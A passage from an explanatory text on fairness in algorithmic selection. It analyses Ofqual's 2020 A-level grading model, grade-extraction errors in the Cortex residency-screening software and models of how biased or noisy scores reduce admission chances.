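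Finally, Ofqual gave each pupil a notional mark based on their rank and the school's predicted grades, then set national grade boundaries so that results across the country came close to a national prediction. This step could move pupils near a boundary up or down a grade, but it used no further evidence about their work.

The formula could also fail a pupil whose teachers expected a pass. If everyone passed in earlier years but the current pupils' GCSE results lower the predicted pass rate by three percentage points, *P* is 97 per cent. In a class of 30, the lowest-ranked pupil then gets a U, the fail grade. FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020* (2020) describes an unnamed school where 12.5 per cent of entrants in one subject had got an A* in the previous three years. The model lowered the school's share of top grades because of the 2020 pupils' GCSE results.

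### The exception for small classes

A handful of past results is a poor guide to this year's pupils, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades where numbers were small. It measured size by combining *n*, the number of pupils taking the subject at the school in 2020, with *h*, the number over the earlier years:

*N* = 1 / (0.5/*n* + 0.5/*h*)

If *N* was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, they got the model's grades, and for values in between Ofqual blended the two. For a school with the same number of pupils every year, *h* is three times *n*, and *N* is 1.5 times the class size. At such a school, classes of three or fewer kept their teachers' grades, and classes of ten or more got the model's. A class of eight has an *N* of 12, which gave the teachers' grades a weight of 30 per cent.

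Pupils in small classes benefited because they kept their teachers' grades, which were generally optimistic. Numbers were small enough for teachers' grades to stand at 72.4 per cent of the schools that entered pupils for Latin, compared with 8.3 per cent for psychology. The share of pupils with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction in Latin and 0.5 points above it in psychology.

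Private schools tend to have smaller classes at this level and offer more of the subjects that few pupils take. The rule did not mention private schools, so any advantage it gave them is a case of disparate impact.

Ofqual had foreseen that pupils in small classes would get better grades. It considered lowering the grades of pupils in larger classes to keep the national total on target, but decided that this would penalise them for other schools' optimistic predictions. The decision protected their grades, but they still had to compete for university places with applicants whose grades the model had not adjusted.

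### Whose grades fell

The model lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' grades, nearly all of them by one grade, and raised about 2 per cent. Results were still better than in 2019. The share of entries with an A or better rose from 25.2 to 27.6 per cent, though teachers had proposed 37.7 per cent. The rise varied by type of school.

| Type of school | A or better, 2019 | A or better, 2020 (model) | Change in percentage points |
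|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy (state-funded, outside local authority control) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Private schools gained the most in percentage points, but they also started much higher. Relative to their 2019 shares, the first two groups each gained about a tenth, while the colleges gained less than 2 per cent. The small-class rule would rarely have helped colleges, because they often teach a subject to large numbers of pupils. Changes in who entered, which happen every year, may also explain some of these differences.

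Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reports that standardisation cut the share of poorer pupils' entries with a C or better by 10.42 percentage points, from 85.02 to 74.6 per cent. The cut was 9.49 points for the middle group and 8.34 for the better-off. At A and A*, however, better-off pupils lost more, according to Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020).

Ofqual's explanation, quoted in Schools Week's *A level results 2020* (2020), was that better-off pupils already get higher grades, which leaves their teachers less room to be over-generous. This is plausible at grade C, which about 80 per cent of better-off pupils' entries reach in a normal year. But the explanation doesn't show that poorer pupils' teachers were wrong in any particular case.

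### Ofqual's equality analysis and its critics

Ofqual compared the gaps between groups in 2020 with those in the 2018 and 2019 exam results and concluded that its process had introduced no bias. In 2019 the share of entries with a C or better was 7.6 percentage points higher for pupils from the least deprived third of neighbourhoods than for those from the most deprived third. Under the model the gap was 6.4 points. The gap at A or better also narrowed, from 7.6 to 7.3 points, though the gap between pupils who did and didn't qualify for free school meals widened from 6.1 to 7.1.

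These figures are compatible with the larger cut for poorer pupils. The figures before and after standardisation imply that teachers' grades would have reduced the neighbourhood gap at grade C to about 4.3 points, and that the model then restored part of it. Poorer pupils therefore did relatively worse under the model than under teachers' grades, the comparison a critic might make, but slightly better than in earlier exams, the comparison Ofqual made. There were no exam results in 2020 to check which comparison was closer to the truth.

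The model was also likely to pass Ofqual's test. It started from each school's past results, so any gap between groups that came from differences between schools would carry over almost automatically. Ofqual itself gave this as a reason to expect that the gaps would not grow. Passing the test shows that the model roughly preserved existing inequalities, but not whether those inequalities were fair.

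Critics were more concerned about individuals, and especially about able pupils at schools with poor past results. At a school where nobody has recently got an A* in a subject, this year's class of 20 might resemble earlier ones except that a pupil from the top GCSE band has replaced one from the fifth band. In Ofqual's example table, 36.1 per cent of the top band got an A*, against 0.5 per cent of the fifth. The new pupil would raise the class's predicted share of A*s by 35.6/20, or about 1.8 percentage points, which is 0.36 of a pupil. The model awarded a grade only if the prediction reached at least half a pupil, so nobody would get an A*.

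If 100 schools each had one such pupil, and those pupils did as well as others in their band, about 36 would have earned an A* in an exam. The model would have given none of them an A* unless the final national adjustment lowered the grade boundary far enough. A social group's average can hide these losses, because other pupils in the group may have received grades that were too high.

Ofqual's data are evidence against a broader version of the complaint, that the model held back able poor pupils as a group. Among pupils in the top third by GCSE results, the share of entries awarded an A or better rose by 3.8 percentage points for those from the most deprived neighbourhoods and by 3.7 for those from the least deprived. A better test would have compared pupils with equally good GCSE results at schools with strong and weak records, because some poor pupils attend strong schools and many pupils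 in the top third were not exceptional for their school.

Ofqual also ran a backtest, which uses past records to estimate how well an algorithm would have performed. In 51 of 55 subjects, more than 90 per cent of predictions on 2019 data were within one grade of the real result, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entrants in a subject. The test assumed that teachers would rank their pupils correctly, which nobody could check in 2020. An error of one grade can be enough for a pupil to miss a university offer.

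Pupils at improving schools could also lose out, because Ofqual chose not to project a school's trend forwards. It had a good statistical reason, since few trends last. In a study of GCSE results, only 0.8 per cent of schools had improved by more than the national average two years running.

A more accurate model would still have been open to a moral objection. Pupils have no control over how earlier classes did, and replacing exams with the model took away their chance to do better than their school's record suggested. Ofqual arranged exams for the autumn, but most university courses would have started by then.

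The International Baccalaureate (IB), whose diploma pupils take in many countries, also cancelled its exams in 2020 and used schools' past records to set grades. Its model combined coursework, teachers' predicted grades and a "school context" factor, which was the same for every pupil taking a subject at a school. Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* reports that the IB denied that the model was an algorithm and declined to publish it. This made it harder to examine than Ofqual's model, whose formula was public. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020) points out, however, that the IB had submitted its model to Ofqual for scrutiny. On 8 August Norway's data protection authority issued a draft order for the IB to redo its grades, according to O'Hare and Amparbeng's *How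 Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*. The order could have affected pupils well beyond Norway.

### The return to teachers' grades

Pupils received the model's A-level grades on 13 August. Four days later Ofqual abandoned them because the public did not have confidence in the approach, according to its *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021). Each pupil then got the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). The share of A-level entries with an A or A* reached 38.1 per cent, up 12.9 percentage points on 2019, an increase that Ofqual's *Grading GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2021* (2020) calls unprecedented.

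This helped able pupils at weak schools if their teachers had recognised their ability. It also brought back differences between schools in how generously they graded, and any prejudice in teachers' judgements. Before the summer, Ofqual had reviewed research on teacher assessment and found that some studies showed bias by gender, ethnicity, special educational needs or first language, but that it was usually small and inconsistent between subjects. Teachers seemed to overpredict more for disadvantaged pupils overall, but less for those with high attainment. If that held in 2020, high-attaining disadvantaged pupils, whom critics of the model most wanted to protect, gained less from teachers' optimism than their classmates did.

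The model had not removed teachers' biases either, because it kept their rankings of pupils. A teacher who underrated a pupil could push her below the cut-off for a grade. Ofqual had considered adjusting for such bias statistically, but it could not tell which schools' rankings were biased or by how much.

Later studies found little bias in the teachers' grades. In a summary published in FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020), Ofqual reported that the most consistent effect was a rise in grades for all groups. The model's grades would have stayed closer to the earlier pattern of differences between groups. Ofqual still concluded, in *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020), that pupils' final grades had not systemically disadvantaged any group it studied.

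There were small exceptions. Tes reported that GCSE pupils eligible for free school meals did worse relative to other pupils than in 2019, by an average of 0.06 of a grade, which is equivalent to about six pupils in every hundred losing one grade in a subject. At A-level, boys' previous advantage over similar girls shrank. Teachers told Ofqual that boys were more likely to make a last-minute push before exams, which was hard to allow for in a predicted grade. The change could therefore mean that teachers slightly favoured girls, or that girls had really caught up.

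Much of this research came from Ofqual, which had run the process it was assessing. Its researchers had no 2020 exam results to compare with the teachers' grades, so they could only look for changes from earlier years. If teachers had underrated a group about as much as earlier exams had, this method would not have detected it.

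## Screening residency applications before the Match

American residency programmes face a version of Ofqual's problem because some medical schools grade much more generously than others. The programmes have to compare applicants from these schools before the Match, when they decide whom to interview. Since July 2025, every programme that recruits through the national application service has had free access to Cortex, software that helps with the comparison but has sometimes displayed the wrong grades.

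### Applicants without an interview

The Match algorithm uses only ranked lists, and a programme normally lists only people it has interviewed. If an applicant ranks a programme that hasn't listed her, the algorithm can't place her there, even if the programme has an empty post. An applicant with no interviews therefore can't match anywhere, however she ranks programmes.

Stability doesn't protect an applicant who is screened out by mistake. If a programme leaves her off its list, the algorithm treats it as preferring an empty post to admitting her. The result therefore counts as stable even if the programme left her off because it misread her grades.

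In *A Study of Otolaryngology Residency Match Outcomes*, applicants who matched in ear, nose and throat surgery had ranked an average of 13.52 programmes in the specialty, compared with 6.68 for those who didn't match. Strong applicants get more interviews and also do better in them, so the number of interviews can't explain the whole difference. But having more interviews also improves an applicant's chances directly. If each listed programme had an independent 15 per cent chance of taking an applicant, someone who listed 13 programmes would match 88 per cent of the time, and someone who listed seven would match 68 per cent of the time.

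### How programmes cut the pile

Directors of one-year preliminary programmes in internal medicine told OPDA (2026), an umbrella body for programme directors, that they receive more than 2,500 applications a season. Reading each one for ten minutes would take over 400 hours. Some directors interview only students from their own medical school, and others wait until after the Match and fill their posts from the applicants left over. OPDA notes in its newsletter that these shortcuts disadvantage graduates of foreign medical schools and of American osteopathic schools, which award a separate medical degree.

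Applicants can help programmes choose by sending a limited number of signals to those that especially interest them. The AAMC, the association of medical colleges that runs the application service, credits signals with reducing the number of applications per person. Signals can also work much like a filter. In allergy and immunology, a specialty that doctors enter after residency, OPDA reports a median interview rate of 60 per cent with a signal and 14 per cent without one. In cardiology, the rate without a signal was close to zero. Applicants presumably send signals where they think they have a chance, so the signal itself may account for only part of these gaps.

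Programmes can also filter applications by recorded fields, such as exam scores. The first part of the main licensing exam became pass/fail in 2022. This left directors with few ways to compare applicants, among them scores on the second part and the prestige of their medical schools, according to *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2025) by Thalamus, the company that makes Cortex. In the otolaryngology study, matched applicants averaged 255.2 on the second part and unmatched applicants 247.8. A programme with a cut-off of 250 would save a lot of reading, but nobody would look at the rest of the application from an applicant who scored 249.

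### Group differences in the files

An application can put a group at a disadvantage before any software processes it. Much of the evidence concerns clerkships, when medical students work on hospital wards and their supervisors assess them. Researchers have reported racial disparities in clerkship grades. Emergency medicine uses a standardised letter that combines a grade, an overall assessment, ratings of seven qualities and a prediction of the student's position on a programme's ranked list. Applicants from racial and ethnic groups under-represented in medicine have received lower ratings in these letters than other applicants. The parts of the letter don't provide independent evidence, because a supervisor who underrates a student on one part will probably do so on the others.

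Medical schools also send a written evaluation of each student. Researchers have used software to count particular words in thousands of these evaluations and found significant differences in how schools describe white and black applicants.

Results for recommendation letters vary. In surgery, letters for men contained more words about achievement, and letters for women more about caring. Chen, Linares Lopez and colleagues note in *Linguistic Analysis of Race and Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation* that researchers have documented gender-biased language in letters for several specialties, including plastic surgery and obstetrics. The study of 2,094 paediatric letters described earlier found no significant difference by gender or race. Word counts can't show whether referees described equal candidates differently or different candidates accurately. They also can't show whether the wording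 kept anyone from getting an interview.

Some medical schools elect their best students to an honour society, Alpha Omega Alpha. Any bias in these elections would affect residency places only if programmes reward membership. In the otolaryngology study, 39.52 per cent of matched applicants were members, compared with 23.88 per cent of unmatched ones, but the gap could easily have arisen by chance (*P* = 0.126). The same was true of graduating from one of the 40 medical schools with the most federal research funding. These results are too uncertain to show whether membership helps.

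Medical Xpress (2024) describes research which found that taking a leave of absence affected students' chances of matching, and that students from under-represented groups accounted for more of the documented leaves than other groups. The researchers didn't know why the students had taken leave, but suggested that mistreatment and discrimination might have contributed. They urged programmes to check whether they were biased against applicants whose training had not followed the usual path.

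### How Cortex produces a percentile

Cortex shows an application's documents and data on one screen. The AAMC says Cortex halves screening time on average. After a pilot in three specialties, the AAMC offered it free to all participating programmes. About 1,500 residency programmes, or 30 per cent, used it in the 2025–26 season, according to GradPilot's *Medical Schools Using AI to Screen Applicants*.

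Cortex's most disputed feature deals with clerkship grades. Medical schools use more than 40 grading scales, and some don't award honours, usually the top grade, at all. At those that do, between 5 and 99.9 per cent of students get it, with an average of 30 to 40 per cent, according to Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025).

1. If the file contains machine-readable text, the software copies it. If the file is a scanned image, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, transcribes it.
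2. A language model picks out the courses and grades, which Cortex sorts into seven core clerkships, such as surgery, paediatrics and psychiatry.
3. If the software can't determine a grade reliably enough, Cortex shows a link to the transcript in place of the grade.
4. Otherwise it shows the grade and, if there are enough grades to compare, a percentile.

The percentile compares an applicant with other students at the same school who took the clerkship in the same period. If *L* per cent got a lower grade and *S* per cent got the same grade, the percentile is *L* + *S*/2. In Thalamus's example, 80 per cent of students pass and 20 per cent fail, so a pass is at 20 + 40 = 60 and a fail is at 10. An honours grade can therefore have very different percentiles, depending on how many students received it.

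| Share of students with honours | Percentile for an honours grade |
|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5 |
| 35% | 82.5 |
| 99.9% | 50 |

Ofqual's model let a school's past results limit its pupils' grades. Cortex percentiles instead treat the students of every school as equally good on average. This could help a strong student from a school that reviewers have never heard of. But if one school's students are better, the percentiles will hide the difference. They also don't help a student at a school where everybody passes, since everyone there is at the 50th percentile.

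Thalamus's explanation of the figure could mislead reviewers. Its methodology document also describes the percentile as the share of students with the same grade or a lower one. By that definition, the passing students in its example would be at 100. A reviewer who sees 60 and applies the definition will conclude that 40 per cent of the class did better, when nobody did. This mistake would do most harm to applicants from schools that award only a pass or a fail.

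Percentiles also carry over any bias in the grades. Suppose a school gives 35 per cent of its students honours, 40 per cent a high pass and 25 per cent a pass. Honours then converts to a percentile of 82.5 and a high pass to 45. If a supervisor's prejudice lowers a student's grade from honours to a high pass, Cortex displays a result 37.5 percentile points lower.

Thalamus has added one feature that uses AI to read personal statements and gives a badge to applicants who express an interest in an academic career. The company developed the first version from a random sample of 500 statements. It intends the feature to reduce differences in how reviewers interpret the statements.

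Programmes can't filter, search or sort applicants by the extracted grades, according to Thalamus' *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025). They can filter by other fields, search for keywords and build their own scorecards. A wrong grade therefore can't trigger an automatic rejection, though a reviewer may still believe it.

### The wrong grades

Programmes began receiving applications on 24 September 2025. Within two weeks, Thalamus had acknowledged reports that some grades in Cortex were wrong. It blamed poor scans and badly aligned pages, and denied that the cause was "AI hallucination", in which a language model invents information. But according to the company's own methodology document, a language model transcribes the scans, and such models can fabricate structure when a transcript is ambiguous. Poor scans therefore don't rule out an error by the model.

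Thalamus ran the affected transcripts through three OpenAI models and compared the results. It also began extracting grades from the medical schools' written evaluations, and displayed whichever source gave the more accurate output. It then checked the output against about 20,000 grades and reported that Cortex was more than 99.3 per cent accurate.

That figure allows an error in up to 0.7 per cent of grades. At that rate, if errors are independent, about 5 per cent of applicants would have at least one wrong grade among their seven (1 − 0.993⁷ = 4.8 per cent). The same mistake would appear at every programme the applicant applied to where reviewers used Cortex, whereas a tired reader's mistake affects one programme.

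The 99.3 per cent figure describes Cortex after the repairs, so it doesn't show how accurate the grades were when the first reviewers saw them. Thalamus' *Cortex Application Screening*, a product page, advertises accuracy of more than 95 per cent. If that were the accuracy for each grade, up to 30 per cent of applicants would have had at least one wrong grade out of seven. The 99.3 per cent may also be slightly too high. If Thalamus used the same 20,000 grades to choose between its two sources and to measure the result, it would have partly fitted the system to the data used to test it.

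Thalamus also said that it had received only ten reports of inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer enquiries, and that in every case reviewers had found the right grade in the original documents. This is weak reassurance, because people report an error only if they notice it, which usually means that they have opened the transcript. It argued too that programmes read the full application anyway. Many probably do, but this feature saves them less time the more transcripts they open.

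Only about 10 per cent of residency programmes had evaluated and selected applicants with Cortex by mid-October, which limits the harm that the early errors can have done. Applicants who applied mainly to those programmes could still have been harmed.

In January 2026 Pletcher and colleagues published a test of Cortex in *The Laryngoscope*, a journal for ear, nose and throat specialists. According to the technology site Futurism, the paper described "persistent errors" that could harm applicants and programmes. *The Algorithm Ate My Residency (And Other Stories for Employers)*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, recounts that doctors at a national meeting saw applicants' grades change on the screen. Thalamus's chief executive told Wired that the display had stuck because someone had clicked too fast.

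That may well be true, but it isn't very reassuring. Reviewers with hundreds of files will click fast, and an accuracy figure for extracted grades would not count display faults. But the doctors' findings don't disprove the company's figure. A programme with 500 applicants and seven grades for each has 3,500 grades on file. At 99.3 per cent accuracy, about 25 of them would be wrong, so anyone who looked carefully would find some errors.

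### Do the errors fall on particular groups?

The 5 per cent estimate assumes that errors are scattered at random, but they probably cluster by school, because students at the same school usually have transcripts in the same format. If Cortex got a fifth of the grades wrong at seven of 200 equally sized schools and made no mistakes elsewhere, the overall error rate would still be 0.7 per cent. But 79 per cent of students at those seven schools would have at least one wrong grade.

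Thalamus could check whether this happens. For each medical school, it calculates precision (the share of extracted grades that are correct) and recall (the share of grades on the transcripts that the software finds). Its public statements give only the overall accuracy, with no figures by school, race, sex or country of training. The published accounts of the *Laryngoscope* test do not compare these groups either.

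Thalamus reports that transcripts from foreign medical schools are more likely to be handwritten, poorly copied, scanned at odd angles or affected by translation problems, all of which can cause errors. The company tries to avoid displaying doubtful grades, so graduates of these schools may more often have a missing grade than a wrong one. They are also less likely to have a percentile, because Cortex needs at least ten grades to show a distribution and few people from any one foreign school apply in the same year.

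If accuracy means the share of displayed grades that are correct, a company could raise it by withholding grades from more of the difficult transcripts. This would be better than displaying false grades, but a hurried reviewer may prefer an application with a complete summary to one with a link to a blurred scan. Thalamus urges reviewers to fully consider applicants whose grades are missing. An experiment could test whether they do by giving reviewers the same application with and without the extracted grades.

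### Chad Markey's experiment

Wired reported in May 2026 on Chad Markey, a student at an Ivy League medical school who applied to 82 residency programmes in the 2025–26 season and received a series of rejections. According to Futurism's summary, he had good grades, at least ten published papers and enthusiastic references. He had also taken three leaves of absence because of ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease that mainly affects the spine. His record listed them as voluntary, although they were medically necessary, as he had explained in a letter.

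Markey suspected that software had penalised him for the wording. According to Kelley Drye, he reconstructed the company's software from its patents, with help from the AI coding tools Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, and created data on 6,000 synthetic applicants. The reconstruction used sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative a text is. It strongly favoured medically accurate descriptions of a leave over the phrase "personal reasons".

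Thalamus denied that it had algorithmically scored or ranked any applicant that season. The AAMC likewise states that Thalamus does not use AI to score applications, or to filter, sort, select or reject applicants automatically, but the AAMC is the company's partner and not an independent source. Its statement also does not cover the percentiles that Cortex calculates or the academic badge it awards, either of which could influence a reviewer.

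The experiment measured Markey's reconstruction, which may differ from Cortex in important ways. A company may never use what its patents describe. Where the patents left out details, Markey and his coding tools had to fill them in, and a different method of sentiment analysis might have produced a smaller gap or none. The experiment therefore does not justify Futurism's claim that the result is compelling evidence about Cortex, or Kelley Drye's treatment of it as the explanation for Markey's rejections.

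The experiment does show how such a penalty could arise. A program that scores an application's tone can turn an administrator's choice of words into a large difference between candidates, even if nobody meant to penalise illness. Any company that plans to score text could test for this by changing only the description of a leave and checking whether the score moves. To find out whether Cortex did this, someone would have to run such pairs of applications through the real software and compare everything that reviewers see, which Thalamus would be best placed to arrange.

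Even if Cortex did penalise the wording, it probably would not explain most of the rejections. If Markey's 82 programmes used Cortex at the national rate, about 25 of them had it. The true number is unknown, because only five confirmed to Wired that they were not using it.

Markey then emailed programmes directly and received ten offers, presumably of interviews, since the Match assigns the posts. He was due to start training in psychiatry at Columbia University in July 2026. His success suggests that the initial screening had overlooked a strong candidate, but it doesn't show why. A personal email can get someone to open a file, which would help an applicant whether the first rejection came from software, an exam cut-off or a hurried reader.

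Kelley Drye asserts that a person would not have rejected Markey over such wording, but human reviewers may well have held the leaves of absence against him on their own. The research in Medical Xpress linked such leaves to students' chances of matching, and it dates from more than a year before Cortex became free to every programme, when far fewer reviewers can have been using it.

### The season that began in 2026

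Applicants couldn't see the grades Cortex displayed for them in 2025–26. Thalamus decided not to email everyone about the errors because it feared causing unnecessary panic, and later apologised to those who would have liked to know. In October 2025 it promised a portal where applicants and medical schools could check the extracted grades, to be ready for the season beginning in July 2026.

The portal was still in development in April 2026, according to OPDA. AAMC's *What You Need to Know About the 2027 ERAS® Application Season* does not list it among the changes. An August briefing for radiology coordinators by Thalamus (2026) does not mention it either, although it covers several other new features for applicants. The company may therefore have missed its date.

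A portal would be useful even if Cortex never misread a transcript. Thalamus found that about 0.6 per cent of applicants had a transcript grade that differed from the one in their school's written evaluation because someone had entered a grade wrongly. OPDA's newsletter gives a margin of error of plus or minus 3 per cent, which can't be right for such a small share. Cortex now withholds a grade when the two documents disagree. This keeps false grades off the screen, but only the applicant or the school can say which document is correct.

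Thalamus has also set up three advisory boards on AI and hired the company Trustible to help it inventory its AI systems and monitor them for bias. If Thalamus publishes the results of this monitoring, they could show whether errors cluster by school or group.

In 2026, the application form began letting applicants mark up to three pieces of scholarly work as their most meaningful, which the AAMC hopes will shift attention from quantity to quality. The average number of works per applicant had risen from 5.9 in 2020 to 9 in 2025, largely because of a few extreme cases and repeated entries for the same poster. The extra entries seem to have helped applicants little, since in most specialties the number of journal articles had almost no correlation with interview invitations (*r* below 0.1).

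More consequential changes may follow. In April 2026 Thalamus was looking for specialties to help it test a tool for modelling programmes' preferences. A programme would choose how much weight to give to academic results, research, experience and other attributes. The tool would then show whom those weights would have selected in earlier years and the effect on measures of bias.

This tool would make the programme state its priorities openly, rather than learning weights from past decisions, and staff could change a weight that shut out a particular group. The weights can't correct a biased clerkship grade, though. A backtest of this kind also can't establish whether the applicants the tool would have chosen would have become good doctors.

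The AAMC is working on models that predict whether a given programme will interview an applicant. OPDA reports that the models were 84 to 91 per cent accurate across eight specialties. As with the admissions models described earlier, these figures mean little unless we know the share of applicants each programme rejects.

Applicants could use these predictions to avoid wasting money on programmes that are unlikely to interview them. The AAMC also suggests that programmes could use them to decide which applications to read in depth. That would be riskier, because the models could carry past reviewers' prejudices into new decisions. Published research offers little guidance on this risk, as only about a quarter of studies of AI in residency and fellowship selection have examined the effect of demographic factors.

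## How a biased score turns into lost places

An applicant whose score is too low loses a place only if the error takes her below the cut-off, the lowest score that wins admission. The harm from a given bias therefore depends on how many places there are. It also depends on whether she has other schools to fall back on, and whether they have made the same mistake about her.

### One school and one cut-off

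Suppose two groups of equal size apply to a school, and true ability in each is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Group A's scores equal their true ability, but group B's scores are only β times their true ability, with β = 0.8. The school admits everyone who scores at least *s*.

Members of A get in if their ability is at least *s*, which is true of a share 1 − *s* of them. Members of B need an ability of *s*/β, so a share 1 − *s*/β get in. If the school has places for a share *k* of all applicants, the average of the two shares must equal *k*:

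½(1 − *s*) + ½(1 − *s*/β) = *k*

*s* = 2(1 − *k*) / (1 + 1/β)

With β = 0.8, the denominator is 2.25. If there are places for half of all applicants, the cut-off is 1/2.25 = 0.444. If there are places for 20 per cent, it is 1.6/2.25 = 0.711. For 5 per cent, the formula gives 0.844, which is wrong because nobody in B can score above 0.8. Group A then fills every place, so ½(1 − *s*) = 0.05 and the cut-off is 0.9.

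| Places, as a share of all applicants | Cut-off | Ability that B needs | Share of A that gets in | Share of B that gets in | B's chance divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.444 | 0.556 | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.711 | 0.889 | 28.9% | 11.1% | 0.38 |
| 5% | 0.900 | out of reach | 10% | 0% | 0 |

The bias is the same in every row, but B's relative chance falls from four-fifths to zero, which it reaches once there are places for only 10 per cent of applicants. Kumar and Vishnoi (2025), in *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations*, derive an equivalent cut-off for the more popular of two institutions.

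The number of people who lose a place follows a different pattern. With 500 applicants in each group, unbiased scores would give B half of the places. With biased scores, B loses 28 of its 250 places in the top row, 44 of 100 in the middle row and all 25 in the bottom row. The loss is largest, at 50 places, when the school takes 10 per cent of applicants. Starting with the most selective school would therefore not necessarily restore the most places.

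When the school takes 20 per cent of applicants, those it admits have an average true ability of 0.88, compared with 0.90 if it had scored everyone correctly, so it may hardly notice the bias. It admits some weaker members of A, but the few members of B who get in are better than their scores indicate.

How much scarcity worsens the effect of bias depends on how ability is distributed. If ability follows a bell curve and bias takes half a standard deviation off B's scores, B's chance of a place is 62% of A's when the cut-off is at A's average, and 27% when it is two standard deviations higher. As the cut-off rises further, B's chance relative to A's keeps falling but never reaches zero.

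Under a Pareto distribution, which has a long upper tail, B loses the same proportion of places however scarce they are. The share of people with ability above *t* is *t*^(−α), where a larger α means fewer people far above the minimum. Multiplying B's scores by β therefore multiplies the share of B above any high cut-off by β^α. Faenza, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing the Filtering Effect in Public School Admissions*, found that this distribution fits the upper range of marks for New York's Specialized High Schools, with α of about 8.9. If β is 0.88, as in the comparison of marks described earlier, β^α is roughly a third, so a 12 per cent discount on the score cuts a disadvantaged student's chances by about two-thirds at every school above the bottom of the range.

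### Students pushed down to less popular schools

A student who misses out on one school usually goes to another, so bias in school choice mostly leads to a place at a worse school. Faenza and colleagues model this with a continuous range of schools from 0, the best, to 1, the worst. All students rank the schools in this order, every school ranks students by score, and there are exactly enough places. The position of a student's school in the range therefore equals the share of students who score higher. Potential follows the same Pareto distribution in both groups, with a minimum of 1, but disadvantaged students' scores are only β times their potential.

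In the researchers' example, α is 3, β is 0.9, and a fifth of students are disadvantaged. Maya, who is disadvantaged, has a potential of 1.4, and Lisa, who isn't, has 1.3. With correct scores, Maya would go to a school 36 per cent of the way down the range and Lisa to one 46 per cent of the way down. But bias lowers Maya's score to 1.26, so she goes to a school 47 per cent of the way down, and Lisa moves up to one 43 per cent of the way down.

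Disadvantaged students keep their order among themselves, because they all lose the same proportion. A disadvantaged student with potential *Z* therefore falls behind only those advantaged students whose potential lies between β*Z* and *Z*. If *p* is the share of students who are disadvantaged, she moves down the range by

(1 − *p*)((β*Z*)^(−α) − *Z*^(−α)) if β*Z* is at least 1, and

(1 − *p*)(1 − *Z*^(−α)) if it is less than 1.

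Few students near the top have similar scores, so few overtake a disadvantaged student there. Scores are closer together further down, so a small deduction lets many more students overtake her. The fall shrinks again near the bottom, because few advantaged students have less potential than she does. The largest fall comes at *Z* = 1/β. In the example, the student at that point should be 73 per cent of the way down the range but ends up 95 per cent of the way down. No advantaged student moves up by more than about 5 percentage points, because a large group shares the gains.

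Faenza and colleagues conclude that help should go mainly to average performers, which is not how most scholarships work. They imagine a city with a limited number of tutoring vouchers, each of which lets a disadvantaged student perform at full potential. Whether the city wants to minimise the largest fall or the total of all falls, it should give them to a band of students in the middle.

The advice to help "average" students means helping those near the admission line, most of whom are well above average for the city. About 29,000 students take the New York test for about 5,000 places, and the researchers left out those with no prospect of a place. If there were vouchers for a tenth of the remaining disadvantaged students, under the model these would go to students with adjusted scores between 527 and 547. Those scores correspond to roughly 465 to 483 before the adjustment, close to the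 475 that the researchers used as the admission line.

If vouchers go to a fixed band of students, a student just above it could gain by deliberately doing worse to qualify, and if she doesn't, students with vouchers may overtake her. The only fixed rule that removes this incentive gives vouchers to everyone above some level, but bias displaces those top students less. The researchers therefore propose a lottery in which a student's chance of a voucher is proportional to her expected fall. They prove that this removes the incentive if potential follows the Pareto distribution and vouchers are not too plentiful. If a city knows nothing about the distribution, the only lotteries guaranteed to remove the incentive are those in which the chance of a voucher never decreases as performance rises.

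Students don't all rank schools alike, though 56 per cent of those who took the test in 2016–17 put either Stuyvesant or Brooklyn Tech first. When Faenza and colleagues reran the assignment with students' actual lists, using deferred acceptance, average performers were still the most displaced and the best band for vouchers was similar. But they still calculated each disadvantaged student's potential by correcting her mark for the assumed bias. The rerun therefore tests the assumption that students share the same preferences, but not the more contentious assumption that the two groups have equal potential.

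The assumption about the voucher's effect is also optimistic. Faenza and colleagues consider vouchers that work only some of the time, but if tutoring helped strong students more than average ones, the best band could move upwards.

### Scores that are right on average but noisy

Suppose now that one group's scores are less reliable than other groups', though no group's are too low on average. This can happen when a school knows little about the grading at an applicant's previous school, or when a model's training data included few people like her.

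In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) study a selector who takes the highest scores and ignores group membership. They show that if true ability follows the same bell curve in both groups, the group with noisier scores is over-represented when fewer than half of applicants get in and under-represented when more than half do. Larger random errors spread that group's scores more widely, so more of its members land above a high cut-off and more land below a low one.

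*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) reaches the opposite result for a selective school, because the school in its model knows how noisy each group's scores are and allows for it. The school treats a high score from a noisy source as partly luck and moves its estimate of the applicant towards the average. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and it can result from the rational use of unequal information without any hostility to the group.

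An example with two groups of equal size shows both results. Ability averages 100 in each group, with a standard deviation of 12. Test errors have a standard deviation of 5 for group A and 16 for group B, so their scores have standard deviations of 13 and 20. A school that corrects for this noise estimates ability by moving each score toward the group average. It keeps 12²/13² ≈ 0.85 of an A applicant's distance from 100, but only 12²/20² = 0.36 of a B applicant's. A score of 120 becomes an ability estimate of 117 for an A applicant and 107 for a B applicant.

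| How the school chooses | Places, as a share of all applicants | Share of A that gets in | Share of B that gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 11% | 6.2% | 15.9% |
| Highest scores | 89% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| Highest estimates, corrected for noise | 11% | 15.9% | 6.2% |
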